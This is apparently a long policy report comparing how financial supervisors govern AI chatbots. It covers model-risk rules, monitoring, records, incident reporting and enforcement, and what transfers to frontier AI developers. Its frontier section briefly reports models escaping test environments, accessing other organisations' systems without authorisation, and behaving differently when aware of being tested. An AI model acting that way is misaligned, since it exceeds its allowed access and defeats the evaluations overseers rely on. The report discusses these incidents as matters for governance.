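The agencies say they made the exclusion because the technology is changing quickly. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision to national banks, they promised to ask "in the near future" for public comments on model risk and on banks' use of AI in particular. They do not appear to have done so by early December. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts their reason. It argues that governance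 still applies to these tools, and that most commentators misread the exclusion as regulators stepping back.

This defence has some merit. If the agencies had written detailed rules for chatbots in 2024, banks might now be following an annual timetable for models that providers replace every few months. But the agencies wrote in 2011 that model risk rises with complexity, uncertain inputs and broader use, all of which apply to customer chatbots. They could also have published principles without technical detail, as Singapore later did.

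Critics say the agencies have left bankers to solve the hardest problems alone, especially with AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, supports this with a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps. The growth figure is weak evidence about banks because it is not limited to finance, and because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of later lawsuits would produce a huge percentage.

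### What examiners have done since

The agencies have no joint guidance on generative AI, but they continue to ask about AI. By June 2026, examiners had begun to raise it in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes the examination questions and risk tiers that a group of state regulators then published in September.

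Responding to the federal position that month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. State attorneys general instead wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which had spent the year placing AI agents outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, as reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

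The most detailed response came on 4 November, when the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those in customer service, and uses the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". Its 16 components range from a system's permitted uses to internal audit. The OCC used AI to help draft the framework, had a person review it, and expects to update it regularly.

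The framework ranks systems mainly by what could go wrong, how much the bank lets the system do and how closely people oversee it. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. At the imaginary bank, the chatbot that answers questions would rank below an agent that makes loan repayments, even if both used the same language model.

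Several of the framework's suggestions address problems that SR 11-7 could not handle. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how much a system's behavior varies randomly, how fast the system changes and how much it relies on models that outside companies keep updating. Before deployment, a bank may also write down what the system is not designed to do and who can invoke it. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which a bank needs if most chats are trivial and a few concern fraud.

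Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC set no expectations for banks and does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework. In practice, a bank's compliance staff will still prepare for any listed subject that an examiner may raise. But if the bank disagrees with an examiner, the examiner cannot cite the framework as a standard that the bank failed to meet. The framework also binds only the OCC's staff. State-licensed banks answer to their state and to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and these supervisors could ask different questions about the same chatbot.

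### Britain's wider definition and narrower reach

Britain's PRA published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. They closely follow SR 11-7, the American guidance, but extend the definition of a model to methods that use statistical or similar techniques to turn input data into qualitative output, such as text. A language model that writes answers therefore fits the British definition much better than the American one.

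The PRA's five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and the measures a bank takes when a model performs poorly. Banks rank models by materiality and complexity, and they can rate a language model as more complex because it is hard to interpret. A senior manager takes overall responsibility for the framework. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based tools that are not models, which could include scripted bots.

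SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. That test made sense when the main worry was that a bad model would leave a bank with too little capital, but it doesn't take into account how many customers a chatbot serves. A building society without that permission, an insurer or a broker could launch the same chatbot without being covered by SS1/23, though the Consumer Duty would still apply to what the chatbot told customers.

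More than half the firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey reported difficulty applying the model risk management principles to vendors' models. Validators can do little to assess a model's design and training data if the vendor discloses neither.

### Singapore's guidelines of October 2026

Singapore's guidelines are broader than the American and British documents because they cover all AI and every kind of financial institution. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) based them on AI in general rather than on models, so a firm does not have to decide whether a chatbot's sentences are quantitative estimates.

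A firm first identifies where it uses AI, then keeps an inventory and assesses how important each use is. In the November 2025 draft, MAS proposed judging importance by the impact on the firm and its customers, the complexity of the AI, and how heavily the firm relies on it. The imaginary bank's chatbot would probably rate high on complexity because it uses a language model, and high on reliance because nobody reads its answers before customers do. If staff used it to draft replies instead, the reliance rating would fall. The firm then applies controls in proportion to the rating, such as testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management, over the system's life.

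MAS gives more weight to complexity than the OCC does. Ranking by consequences alone can overlook the unforeseen ways a complicated system fails, though counting complexity can divert scarce validators to a complex but harmless drafting tool. The two approaches roughly agree on customer chatbots, but the OCC's seems safer for simple agents that move money.

The main known change from the draft is the timetable. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines* describes a proposed 12-month transition for all requirements. The final version keeps that period for oversight and risk management systems, which firms should have by 7 October 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2028 as the later date for controls over each system's life cycle and for the requirement that firms have enough skill and capacity.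 In the year between, a bank should know that its chatbot ranks as important but need not yet have all the controls that ranking requires. This order makes sense because a firm cannot set controls for systems it has not listed, but customers will be using the chatbot before all its controls are due.

MAS says that respondents to the consultation strongly supported principles applied in proportion to risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). Firms have an obvious reason to like principles, which leave most of the choices to them. The trade association ASIFMA (2026), whose members include banks and securities firms across Asia, also backed the aim of responsible adoption in its January response. The breadth of the guidelines will probably cause the most difficulty. AI now comes inside email, spreadsheet and customer-record software, sometimes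 through an update that the firm did not request, so a complete inventory could contain hundreds of trivial entries. The extra year for controls helps firms with the work on important systems but does not shorten the inventory.

### Korea and the EU

The Korean FSC's revised guideline, in effect by June 2026, brings AI under the internal controls that financial firms must already have. Although the guideline is not law, Korean law requires executives to check the controls in their own areas, so an executive who ignored the chatbot's controls could be sanctioned. This gives the guideline more weight than the American framework, which examiners cannot enforce.

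The FSC's December 2025 draft was based on seven principles, including governance, reliability and security. One treats AI as an aid to people. That principle suits loan screening, where an officer can read the score before deciding, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot, because no employee sees the reply before the customer does. A Korean bank therefore has to show in other ways that people remain in charge, such as through regular reviews of past chats and the power to switch the chatbot off.

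EU supervisors have no common equivalent of SR 11-7 that covers all of a bank's models. Their detailed rules concern models that calculate capital. In November 2025, the EBA compared the AI Act with existing banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring, and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. A bank's customer chatbot therefore falls under general governance rules, DORA's rules on technology and the AI Act's notice requirement, but EU supervisors have not issued a document on how to validate it.

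Insurers have more guidance. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion covers AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including service chatbots. EIOPA expects insurers to first assess a system's impact, based on factors such as how many customers it affects, whether any are vulnerable, how independently it acts and whether it deals with customers directly. It then expects controls over data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security in proportion to that impact. Insurers that cannot fully explain a system can compensate with other measures, such as closer human oversight, which is a realistic approach to language models. The opinion is addressed to national authorities, so its effect depends on what each authority asks of its insurers. EIOPA plans to review the authorities' practice after two years.

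### One chatbot, six results

The table is based on a chatbot that uses a language model to answer logged-in customers' questions about the firm's products, but makes no decisions and moves no money. Firms everywhere do their own ranking, so the third column is an estimate.

| Firm | Is the chatbot covered? | Likely rank | Controls that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national bank | Not by the April 2026 guidance; the OCC's examiners can use their November framework | Middle, because it reaches customers but cannot act | The bank's own choice, which examiners may question |
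| Large UK bank with its own capital models | Yes, as a model with qualitative output | Upper or middle tier | Inventory entry, independent validation, regular review, a responsible senior manager |
| Singapore bank | Yes, as AI | High, because customers receive answers that nobody has checked | Inventory by October 2027; testing, oversight, monitoring and change controls by October 2028 |
| South Korean bank | Yes, as AI under internal controls | Below loan screening | Checks by the responsible executive, human oversight |
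| EU insurer | Yes, under EIOPA's opinion | Depends on the insurer's impact assessment | Proportionate controls over data, records, accuracy and human oversight |
| EU bank | Only by general rules on governance and technology | No set ranking | Technology controls under DORA, AI notice |

A bank that operates in London and Singapore could keep a single inventory and validate the chatbot once for both supervisors, as long as it recorded each use separately and retested the chatbot whenever the provider changed the model. American banks could do the same voluntarily, and many large ones probably will, since they already employ validators. The firms most likely to skip independent validation are those that have few validators and whose supervisors have not asked for it in writing, such as a British broker or a small European bank. Such firms also buy finished chatbots most often, so the vendor's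 test results may be their only evidence of how the chatbot performs.

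## Monitoring, record keeping and enforcement after launch

A small firm that launched its chatbot with only the vendor's test results can still learn how well it works from its daily conversations with customers. These conversations are harder to assess than test results because nobody has written reference answers to the new questions.

### What to watch

Staff at a large bank cannot read every chatbot conversation. NatWest's chatbot, Cora, handled more than 11 million customer interactions in 2024, according to BCLP. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 500 people working full time. A bank can instead have an automated grader mark every conversation, while staff read a random sample and whatever the grader flags.

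Suppose a bank's chatbot handles a million chats a year, about 20,000 a week, and normally gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 chats. Staff read 300 random chats a week, which takes 25 hours, and raise an alarm if they find three or more harmful answers. If the harmful rate stays the same, they will raise a false alarm about once in five years. If it rises to 1%, they will raise the alarm in 58% of weeks, so the bank will probably notice within two weeks.

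The sample is much less likely to catch an error that affects only one subject. Suppose someone uploads the wrong fee sheet and the chatbot misstates the early-repayment charge to all 100 customers who ask about it each week. A sample of 300 would contain one or two of those chats, and staff would raise the alarm in only 27% of weeks. On average, the bank would take almost four weeks to react, by which time about 370 customers would have the wrong answer.

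Two cheap checks would find the error sooner. The bank can ask the live chatbot a few hundred questions with known answers every night. If any of them cover early repayment, the bank will learn of the problem with the fee sheet the next morning, provided that it took the reference answer from the loan contracts and not from the same sheet. The bank can also compare the charges the chatbot quotes with those the bank later collects, which finds errors the test questions don't cover.

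The effects of a model update often appear first in the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, such as how often it refuses questions. If the chatbot receives about 2,750 questions a day and refuses 8% of them, it refuses about 220, and chance will rarely move that number outside 190 to 250. An update that raised the rate to 12% would produce about 330 refusals, which the bank could see on the first day. The bank would still have to read some of them to learn whether the new refusals were mistakes. A sudden fall in refusals or transfers to staff deserves as much attention as a rise, because the model may have started guessing.

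If one in 50 of the 370 misinformed customers later complained, the bank would receive about seven complaints over several weeks. Staff who logged them under "charges" would probably never connect them with the chatbot, so the complaint form needs a field for where the customer got the information. The FCA has reviewed how firms handle complaints data and look for root causes, as Linklaters reports in *FCA feeds back to firms on complaints and root cause analysis*.

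If 5% of chats come from customers whom the bank has recorded as vulnerable, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 such chats, so the bank needs a separate sample for that group. That sample will still miss vulnerable customers who have never told the bank about their circumstances.

British firms already have to do much of this under the Consumer Duty, which requires them to monitor whether customers get good outcomes. On 27 July 2026 the FCA published a review of how they do it, covering their strategy, use of data and testing, and governance, according to CMS's *FCA Review*. The FCA expects simpler monitoring from smaller firms, according to Financial Institutions News. That is reasonable for a broker with 50 chats a day, whose staff could read a fifth of them in under an hour.

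### Switching it off

A firm that finds a serious error at two in the morning needs to have decided already who can act and what they can switch off. Turning off the whole chatbot is rarely the best first step. At the imaginary bank, the duty manager might have four options, from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. Remove the faulty document from the library.
2. Block the topic, so that anyone who asks about early repayment sees text that staff have approved.
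3. Return to the previous version of the model, if the provider still offers it.
4. Replace the chatbot with the old scripted bot or with a telephone number.

The last option is difficult for a bank that has cut its call centre. A million chats a year is about 2,700 a day. At 12 minutes each, they would take about 550 staff hours a day, or nearly 70 advisers on full shifts. A bank that cannot find those advisers has a reason to leave a faulty chatbot running. It can reduce the problem by keeping the scripted bot in working order and rehearsing the change on a quiet day.

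### Finding and repaying everyone affected

Once the bank has stopped the error, it has to find the customers who received it. Searching for a phrase is not enough, because the wording varies. If the bank recorded which passages the chatbot used for each reply, it can retrieve every reply based on the wrong fee sheet. If the model invented the charge without a source, the bank has to run a grader over every chat on the subject. Staff should then read a sample of the chats that the grader passed, to estimate how many errors it missed.

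The bank would then compare the list with customers' accounts. Of the 370 customers whom the chatbot wrongly told that repayment was free, perhaps 150 repaid, and 90 of those paid a charge. At £90 each, refunding all 90 would cost £8,100, probably less than working out what each would have done with the right answer. An ombudsman might award less, but refunding everyone would avoid disputes. The other 280 customers need a correction, because some may be about to repay.

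Errors that discourage customers from acting are harder to repair. If the fee sheet had instead listed a nonexistent 2% charge, some customers would have kept their loans, and nothing in their accounts would show why. A customer with £9,000 outstanding and 27 months left, like the one in the earlier example, would have lost about £650 by not repaying early, far more than the £90 charge. The bank could find that customer only through the chat record.

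The UK's Consumer Duty requires firms to put right foreseeable harm they have caused customers, with compensation where appropriate, even if the customers have not complained. Under FCA guidance, firms that receive a complaint should also consider other customers who suffered from the same problem. American banks more often repay whole groups of customers because an authority orders them to.

### What American brokers must supervise and store

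American brokers have the clearest rules on chatbot records. FINRA set out its position on generative AI in June 2024, in Regulatory Notice 24-09, FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024). Its rules apply to a language model as they do to any other technology, and Mayer Brown's *FINRA Reminds Members of Regulatory Obligations When Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stresses that the notice created no new requirements. Three existing duties matter most for a chatbot:

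- Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a system for supervising its business that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance.
- Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and bans false or misleading claims.
- SEC rules require brokers to keep written communications about their business for at least three years.

Rule 2210 is hard to apply to chatbots because it classifies written messages by how many retail investors receive them. A message that reaches more than 25 within 30 days is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must normally approve before use. A message that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so its replies look like correspondence. But if 26 customers ask the same question within 30 days and get almost the same answer, the broker has in effect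 sent a retail communication that nobody approved. A cautious broker could have a supervisor approve standard answers to the most common questions.

FINRA gave more detail in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, the first to include a section on generative AI (Covington, 2025). It suggested that firms monitor and log prompts and responses, and track which version of the model they used. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) found the report much more specific than the previous year's edition. FINRA also wants firms to capture AI-enabled communications in their official records and to manage changes in technology (McGuireWoods, 2025).

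These suggestions do not have the force of rules. A broker can break an SEC rule by failing to keep a chatbot's written replies to customers, but a broker that keeps the replies without recording the model version has only ignored a suggestion. The difference matters less in practice, because a broker that cannot tell which model gave a bad answer will struggle to show that it supervised the chatbot properly.

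To reconstruct an answer, a firm needs the customer's question, the standing instructions, the passages given to the model, the reply, the model version and any action by a guardrail. Logging the full prompt, rather than only what the customer typed, captures the instructions and passages. At 50 kilobytes a chat, a year's records for a million chats would fit on a cheap laptop. The firm has to record all this during the chat because the provider may have retired the model by the time a customer complains.

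### How long to keep it

Customers tell chatbots about illness, divorce and debt, so complete chat records are among the most sensitive data a bank holds. EU and UK data protection law allows a firm to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data, and lets people ask for deletion. A firm can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Some laws set how long firms must keep records. EU investment firms must keep electronic communications about customers' orders for five years, or up to seven if the supervisor asks. Korean firms must generally keep records of financial product sales for ten years. A chat about a charge on an existing loan often falls outside such rules, so the bank has to choose a period and justify it. Customers in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, which is a reasonable argument for keeping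 the chats that long.

Removing names would protect customers' privacy but make it impossible to repay them. A sensible compromise is to keep the identified record under tight access for as long as customers can claim, and to strip names and account numbers from the copies that developers use to improve the chatbot. American brokers face a similar problem because, as ACA Global's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* points out, the SEC's Regulation S-P requires written procedures for safeguarding customer information.

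### When a firm must tell its supervisor

Supervisors wrote most incident-reporting rules for outages and cyberattacks, so the rules fit a chatbot that crashes better than one that stays online and misinforms hundreds of customers.

| | Main duty to report | First report due | Would a repeated wrong answer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | General duty to tell the FCA about serious matters; separate incident rules from March 2027 | Immediately, under the general duty | Yes, if the harm or the rule breach is serious |
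| EU | Major technology incidents, under DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours of discovering it | Doubtful |
| US | Serious computer-security incidents at banks; significant rule breaches at brokers | 36 hours for banks, 30 days for brokers | Rarely for banks; for brokers, if it amounts to a widespread breach |
| South Korea | Failures and security breaches in electronic finance | Without delay | Probably not |
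| Singapore | Malfunctions and security incidents with a severe effect on operations or a material effect on service | Within an hour of discovery | Only if it materially affects service |

From 18 March 2027, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England will share a single regime for operational incident and third-party reporting (FCA's *PS26/2* (2026)). HFW's *UK* links the rules to firms' growing reliance on outside suppliers and to rapid technological change, including AI. About 90% of the firms that only the FCA supervises will file a shorter, standard report, according to *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*. The regime will apply alongside data protection law and, for firms that also operate in the EU, DORA (Morgan Lewis' *Looking Ahead* (2026)).

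In its 2024 consultation, the FCA proposed to define an operational incident as an event that disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to customers or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of their data. A chatbot that shows one customer another's balance would qualify if the disruption was serious enough, but one that misstates a charge has arguably not disrupted the firm's operations. The FCA (2026) has published guidance with examples of what to report, and an example about wrong answers from an AI system would make it much clearer whether firms must report them.

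Near misses are also worth collecting. If the nightly test catches a bad fee sheet before any customer sees it, the bank has no harm to report, but other banks could learn from the mistake. DORA lets firms report significant cyber threats voluntarily, and a supervisor could accept voluntary reports of AI near misses too. Firms would be more willing to send these reports if the supervisor promised not to use them as evidence for a fine.

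The British regime also requires firms to report their important arrangements with suppliers. The FCA expects the data to help it spot suppliers that could become critical to the financial system. The data could also show how many British chatbots depend on the same few model providers.

### Penalties so far

Few, if any, financial firms have been publicly penalised for what a generative chatbot told customers. In autumn 2026, lawyers were still describing enforcement over AI failings in Britain as imminent. Supervisors also resolve many problems by privately telling firms to fix them, so the public record understates their activity.

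The nearest cases concern other automated services, messages written by outsiders, and false claims about AI.

| Date | Authority | Company | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | FINRA | Robinhood, a broker | Gave customers false information and let software approve options accounts with little oversight | $57 million fine, about $12.6 million to customers |
| August 2022 | CFPB | Hello Digit, a savings app | Promised no overdrafts, but its algorithm caused them | $2.7 million fine, plus repayments |
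| December 2022 | FCA and PRA | TSB, a bank | Mismanaged the move to a new computer platform | £48.65 million fine |
| March 2024 | FINRA | M1 Finance, a broker | Did not review or keep posts by influencers it paid | $850,000 fine |
| March 2024 | SEC | Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers | Made false claims about their use of AI | $225,000 and $175,000 fines |
| October 2024 | CFPB | Apple and Goldman Sachs | Mishandled customers' disputes over credit card transactions | $25 million and $45 million fines, plus at least $19.8 million to customers |

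The Apple case is the closest to a chatbot failure. When customers reported wrong transactions through an app but did not complete a second form, Apple did not pass the dispute to Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card. A chatbot that promises to open a dispute and fails to do so would cause the same harm. The M1 Finance case suggests that a broker remains responsible for promotional messages it did not write, which would make it harder for a firm to avoid responsibility by blaming its language model.

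In the two SEC cases, by contrast, Delphia and Global Predictions told investors that they used AI in ways they did not. The SEC could prove this by comparing the advertisements with the software, without examining whether any AI system gave a wrong answer. These cases show that supervisors will punish exaggeration about AI, but they give little guidance on how accurate a chatbot has to be. A firm that advertised a 99.9% accuracy rate without evidence would risk a similar penalty even if customers lost nothing.

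Fines for missing records are a more immediate risk. FINRA has fined several firms for failing to keep records, often because staff used messaging apps that the firm did not monitor, according to *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks*, a page by Global Relay, which sells archiving services. By late 2024 the SEC had collected more than $2 billion in similar cases. It is easier to prove that a chat log is missing than that an answer was misleading, so the first American penalty involving a broker's chatbot may well concern record keeping.

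Enforcement is also slow. TSB's fine came more than four and a half years after its computer failure in April 2018. Many firms started using generative chatbots with customers only in 2024 or later, so the lack of penalties in 2026 does not show that the chatbots are harmless or that supervisors tolerate their errors.

### The 200 firms

The most alarming evidence from Britain is the Law360 report, mentioned earlier, that the FCA had detected AI failings at more than 200 financial companies. The article attributes the warning of a coming crackdown to lawyers, who have a professional interest in clients taking it seriously.

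The FCA uses milder language, saying that its October examples are meant to support safe and responsible adoption and referring in their title to "areas for improvement". Some of the examples come from schemes such as AI Live Testing, in which firms volunteered to show the FCA their work in progress, and a weakness in a prototype is not a breach of the rules. Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, also presents the examples as help for firms on where to improve.

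Both accounts can be right if "failings" means weaknesses that the FCA wants firms to fix. In that case, the figure is good evidence that weak controls are common, but it doesn't show how many firms broke a rule or how many customers lost money. It also isn't specific to chatbots, since the FCA's examples cover AI in general.

The FCA may soon find such weaknesses faster. On 19 October it said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse firms' activities and step in sooner (Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). This will work for chatbots only if firms keep complete logs and all count errors the same way.

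## What transfers to the governance of other AI systems

The FCA can plan to use AI to supervise firms because those firms must hand over their records when it asks. It has that power only over companies that need its permission to operate. Whether its tools would work for a hospital's chatbot, for ChatGPT or for a company training a new model depends largely on what would replace that power.

### What financial supervision rests on

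Financial supervision has five supports, and the imaginary bank's chatbot has all of them:

1. A licence that the supervisor can withdraw. A bank cannot operate without one, so it takes even non-binding guidance seriously.
2. A known firm that pays. The loan customer can claim the £90 from the bank without finding out who built the model.
3. Standing access. Examiners can ask for the chat logs at any time, even if they do not suspect a breach.
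4. Named managers. Someone inside the bank could lose a career over the chatbot.
5. Harms that show up in money. The bank can list the 90 customers who paid a charge after the chatbot told them there was none, and refund them.

Supervisors' documents about AI are much easier to copy than these conditions. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, whose members include authorities from all five jurisdictions, opened a consultation on its 12 sound practices for adopting AI. The practices are for all types of financial institutions, and the first four concern organisation-wide governance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

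Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the topics the practices cover. The governance group covers the role of a firm's board, accountability, adding AI to existing risk management, and the ability to adapt. Another group covers the life of an AI system, from rating its importance and choosing a model to data, explanations, performance and human oversight. The rest deal with technology risks such as cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board intends the practices to complement existing frameworks, according to Structured Retail Products' *FSB sets out guidance to support responsible AI deployment*. The Financial Stability Board (2026) also asked respondents whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI.

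Supervisors therefore agree on how a firm should organise itself, but the five jurisdictions differ or have no rule on customer compensation and acceptable error rates. A hospital or an AI developer could adopt nearly all 12 practices next month. However, a bank that ignored them would face questions from examiners who can restrict its business, and most AI developers have no such examiner.

### Which tool needs which condition

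Naming a responsible manager works only if that person faces consequences for neglect. The FCA can ban a manager from the whole industry. An AI company can name a head of safety, but if that person does the job badly, usually only the company can respond.

Holding firms responsible for models they get from outside providers works only if a solvent company offers the model to the public. It works best if that company also knows something the model provider does not, such as the terms of the customer's loan.

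Independent validation depends least on the law. A company can do it voluntarily, provided that the validators can recognise a wrong answer and are not punished for reporting one. Live trials are suitable only when any harms would be small, quick to appear and reversible. Incident reporting needs an agreed definition of an incident and a recipient who can act on the reports. Resident examiners, who work inside a bank all year, need a legal right to be there and the power to require the bank to make changes.

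| Tool | Health or legal chatbot | General-purpose chatbot | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named accountability | Strong, because professionals hold personal licences | Weak, because nobody can ban the manager | Weak, for the same reason |
| Deployer answers for a bought-in model | Works where a hospital or law firm runs the chatbot | Usually no separate deployer | Usually no separate deployer |
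| Independent validation | Works for narrow questions | Works one subject at a time | Works for abilities, poorly for rare catastrophes |
| Supervised live trial | Needs a professional to check the output | Hard to confine to a few users or topics | Unsafe for the worst harms |
| Incident reports | Work, and already exist for medicines and devices | Would help to find patterns | Work well for near misses |
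| Resident examiners | Periodic inspections are more usual | Less necessary, because outsiders can test the product | Most useful here, but present only by agreement |

### Health and legal chatbots

Most of the conditions hold when a patient on blood thinners asks a hospital's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe, because the hospital needs permission to operate, has insurance or indemnity, and employs doctors who can lose their licences. Individual accountability is arguably stronger than in banking, since a British senior manager is approved for a particular role at one firm, while a doctor who is struck off cannot practise anywhere in the country.

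The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, relied on similar conditions when it authorised Garfield.Law in 2025. The firm uses a language model to help small businesses recover debts through the small claims court. Named solicitors are accountable for its work, the firm must carry insurance, and clients approve each step. The system does not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. The authority accepted a narrow service, much as the imaginary bank limited its launch to questions about loans.

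Counting the harm is more difficult. The hospital could adapt the bank's check, which compares quoted charges with charges taken, by finding every chat that advised a patient to wait and checking whether that patient had an emergency admission in the following week. This would miss patients who went to another hospital. It would also include some who would have become just as ill if they had come in at once.

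Some of the harm also cannot be reversed. A bank can refund a charge, but compensation will not return a home to a tenant who lost it after reading the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. A limited launch in which reviewers tolerate seven harmful answers out of 3,000 may be reasonable for loan charges but would be indefensible for drug doses.

Trials in health therefore need a professional to check the output before it reaches patients. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can work alone. Even if all 250 are correct, the 3/*n* rule only bounds the error rate at about 1.2%, so the next 10,000 renewals could still include up to about 120 errors.

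Health regulation also has a tool that financial supervisors could borrow. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan describing how the model may change and how the maker will test each change. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Banks have no equivalent for rented language models. But the agency can offer this only because the maker needs its approval to sell the device.

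Many health and legal chatbots come from companies with no professional licence. Like general-purpose chatbots that discuss money, they raise the question of whether they fall within the regulatory perimeter. Enforcement against them has concerned advertising, as in the early financial cases. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company paid $193,000.

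### General-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot lacks most of the five conditions. Its provider has no licence that could be revoked, limits what users can claim from it, and cannot check an answer against the user's loan agreement.

If a whole chatbot needed a licence, withdrawing that licence would be too drastic a sanction to use. No authority is likely to shut down ChatGPT for everyone over poor answers about pensions. A supervisor would need narrower powers, such as ordering the provider to block a topic or correct a recurring error. Bank supervisors similarly restrict one line of business much more often than they close a bank.

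Supervisors need no new powers to test general-purpose chatbots, because anyone can question them. A supervisor could ask each of five chatbots 3,000 questions with clear answers, such as current tax rates and deposit protection limits, every year and publish the results. Marking the answers at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours, less than one person's working year. Health and legal authorities could do the same for drug interactions and court deadlines. Unlike the results from Which?'s small samples and Saturn's strict marking, these would be comparable, which would give providers a reason to improve.

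Test results would become outdated whenever a provider changed its model, and providers might tune their models to questions that resemble the test. A user's stored history can also change an answer. Even so, the public would learn more from an annual test with fresh questions than from the current disclaimers, and the supervisor could run it without anyone's consent.

### Frontier AI developers

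Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable models. The main fears are that a model will help someone make a weapon, break into important computer systems, or act against the people who are supposed to control it.

Smaller incidents have already occurred. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models got beyond their intended environments. Incident reporting suits such cases because each event is distinct and other developers can check their own tests for the same weakness.

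Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition of a critical safety incident focuses on serious harm, so a model's escape from a test environment might not count if it hurt nobody. Financial incident rules have a similar gap for chatbots' wrong answers.

Sampling is of little use against rare catastrophes. If a model performs a billion tasks a year, keeping the chance of a catastrophe in that year below 1% requires a risk per task below one in 100 billion. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need 300 billion independent tests without a catastrophe to show this, which is as many tasks as the model performs in 300 years.

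Those tests would also have to resemble real use. The evaluation company Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A credit model's predictions, by contrast, do not change because it is being tested. A test of an AI model alone may also understate what a complete agent can do. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, points out that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

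Bank supervisors prepare for a rare catastrophe, the collapse of a large bank, without using sampling to estimate its likelihood. They assume it could happen and require banks to hold capital against losses, keep assets they can sell quickly, and plan for an orderly closure. An AI developer could similarly restrict what its models can access, protect them from theft, and rehearse a shutdown. This is probably the most useful idea that frontier developers could take from finance, because it does not require knowing the error rate. It is still unclear how much protection would be enough, whereas a bank can at least measure its losses and capital in the same currency.

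Compensation would also fail in the worst cases. A developer could refund customers after a billing error, but no company could pay for a pandemic that its model had helped to cause, and money would not bring back the people who died. So although the threat of having to pay compensation deters banks quite well from misstating charges, it cannot be the main safeguard.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

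In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. On 15 October the company announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun working in its offices, and likened them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or has commercial value. The company wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions.

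METR's staff have company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish their findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. These terms are better than those of an earlier assignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked its publication altogether, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

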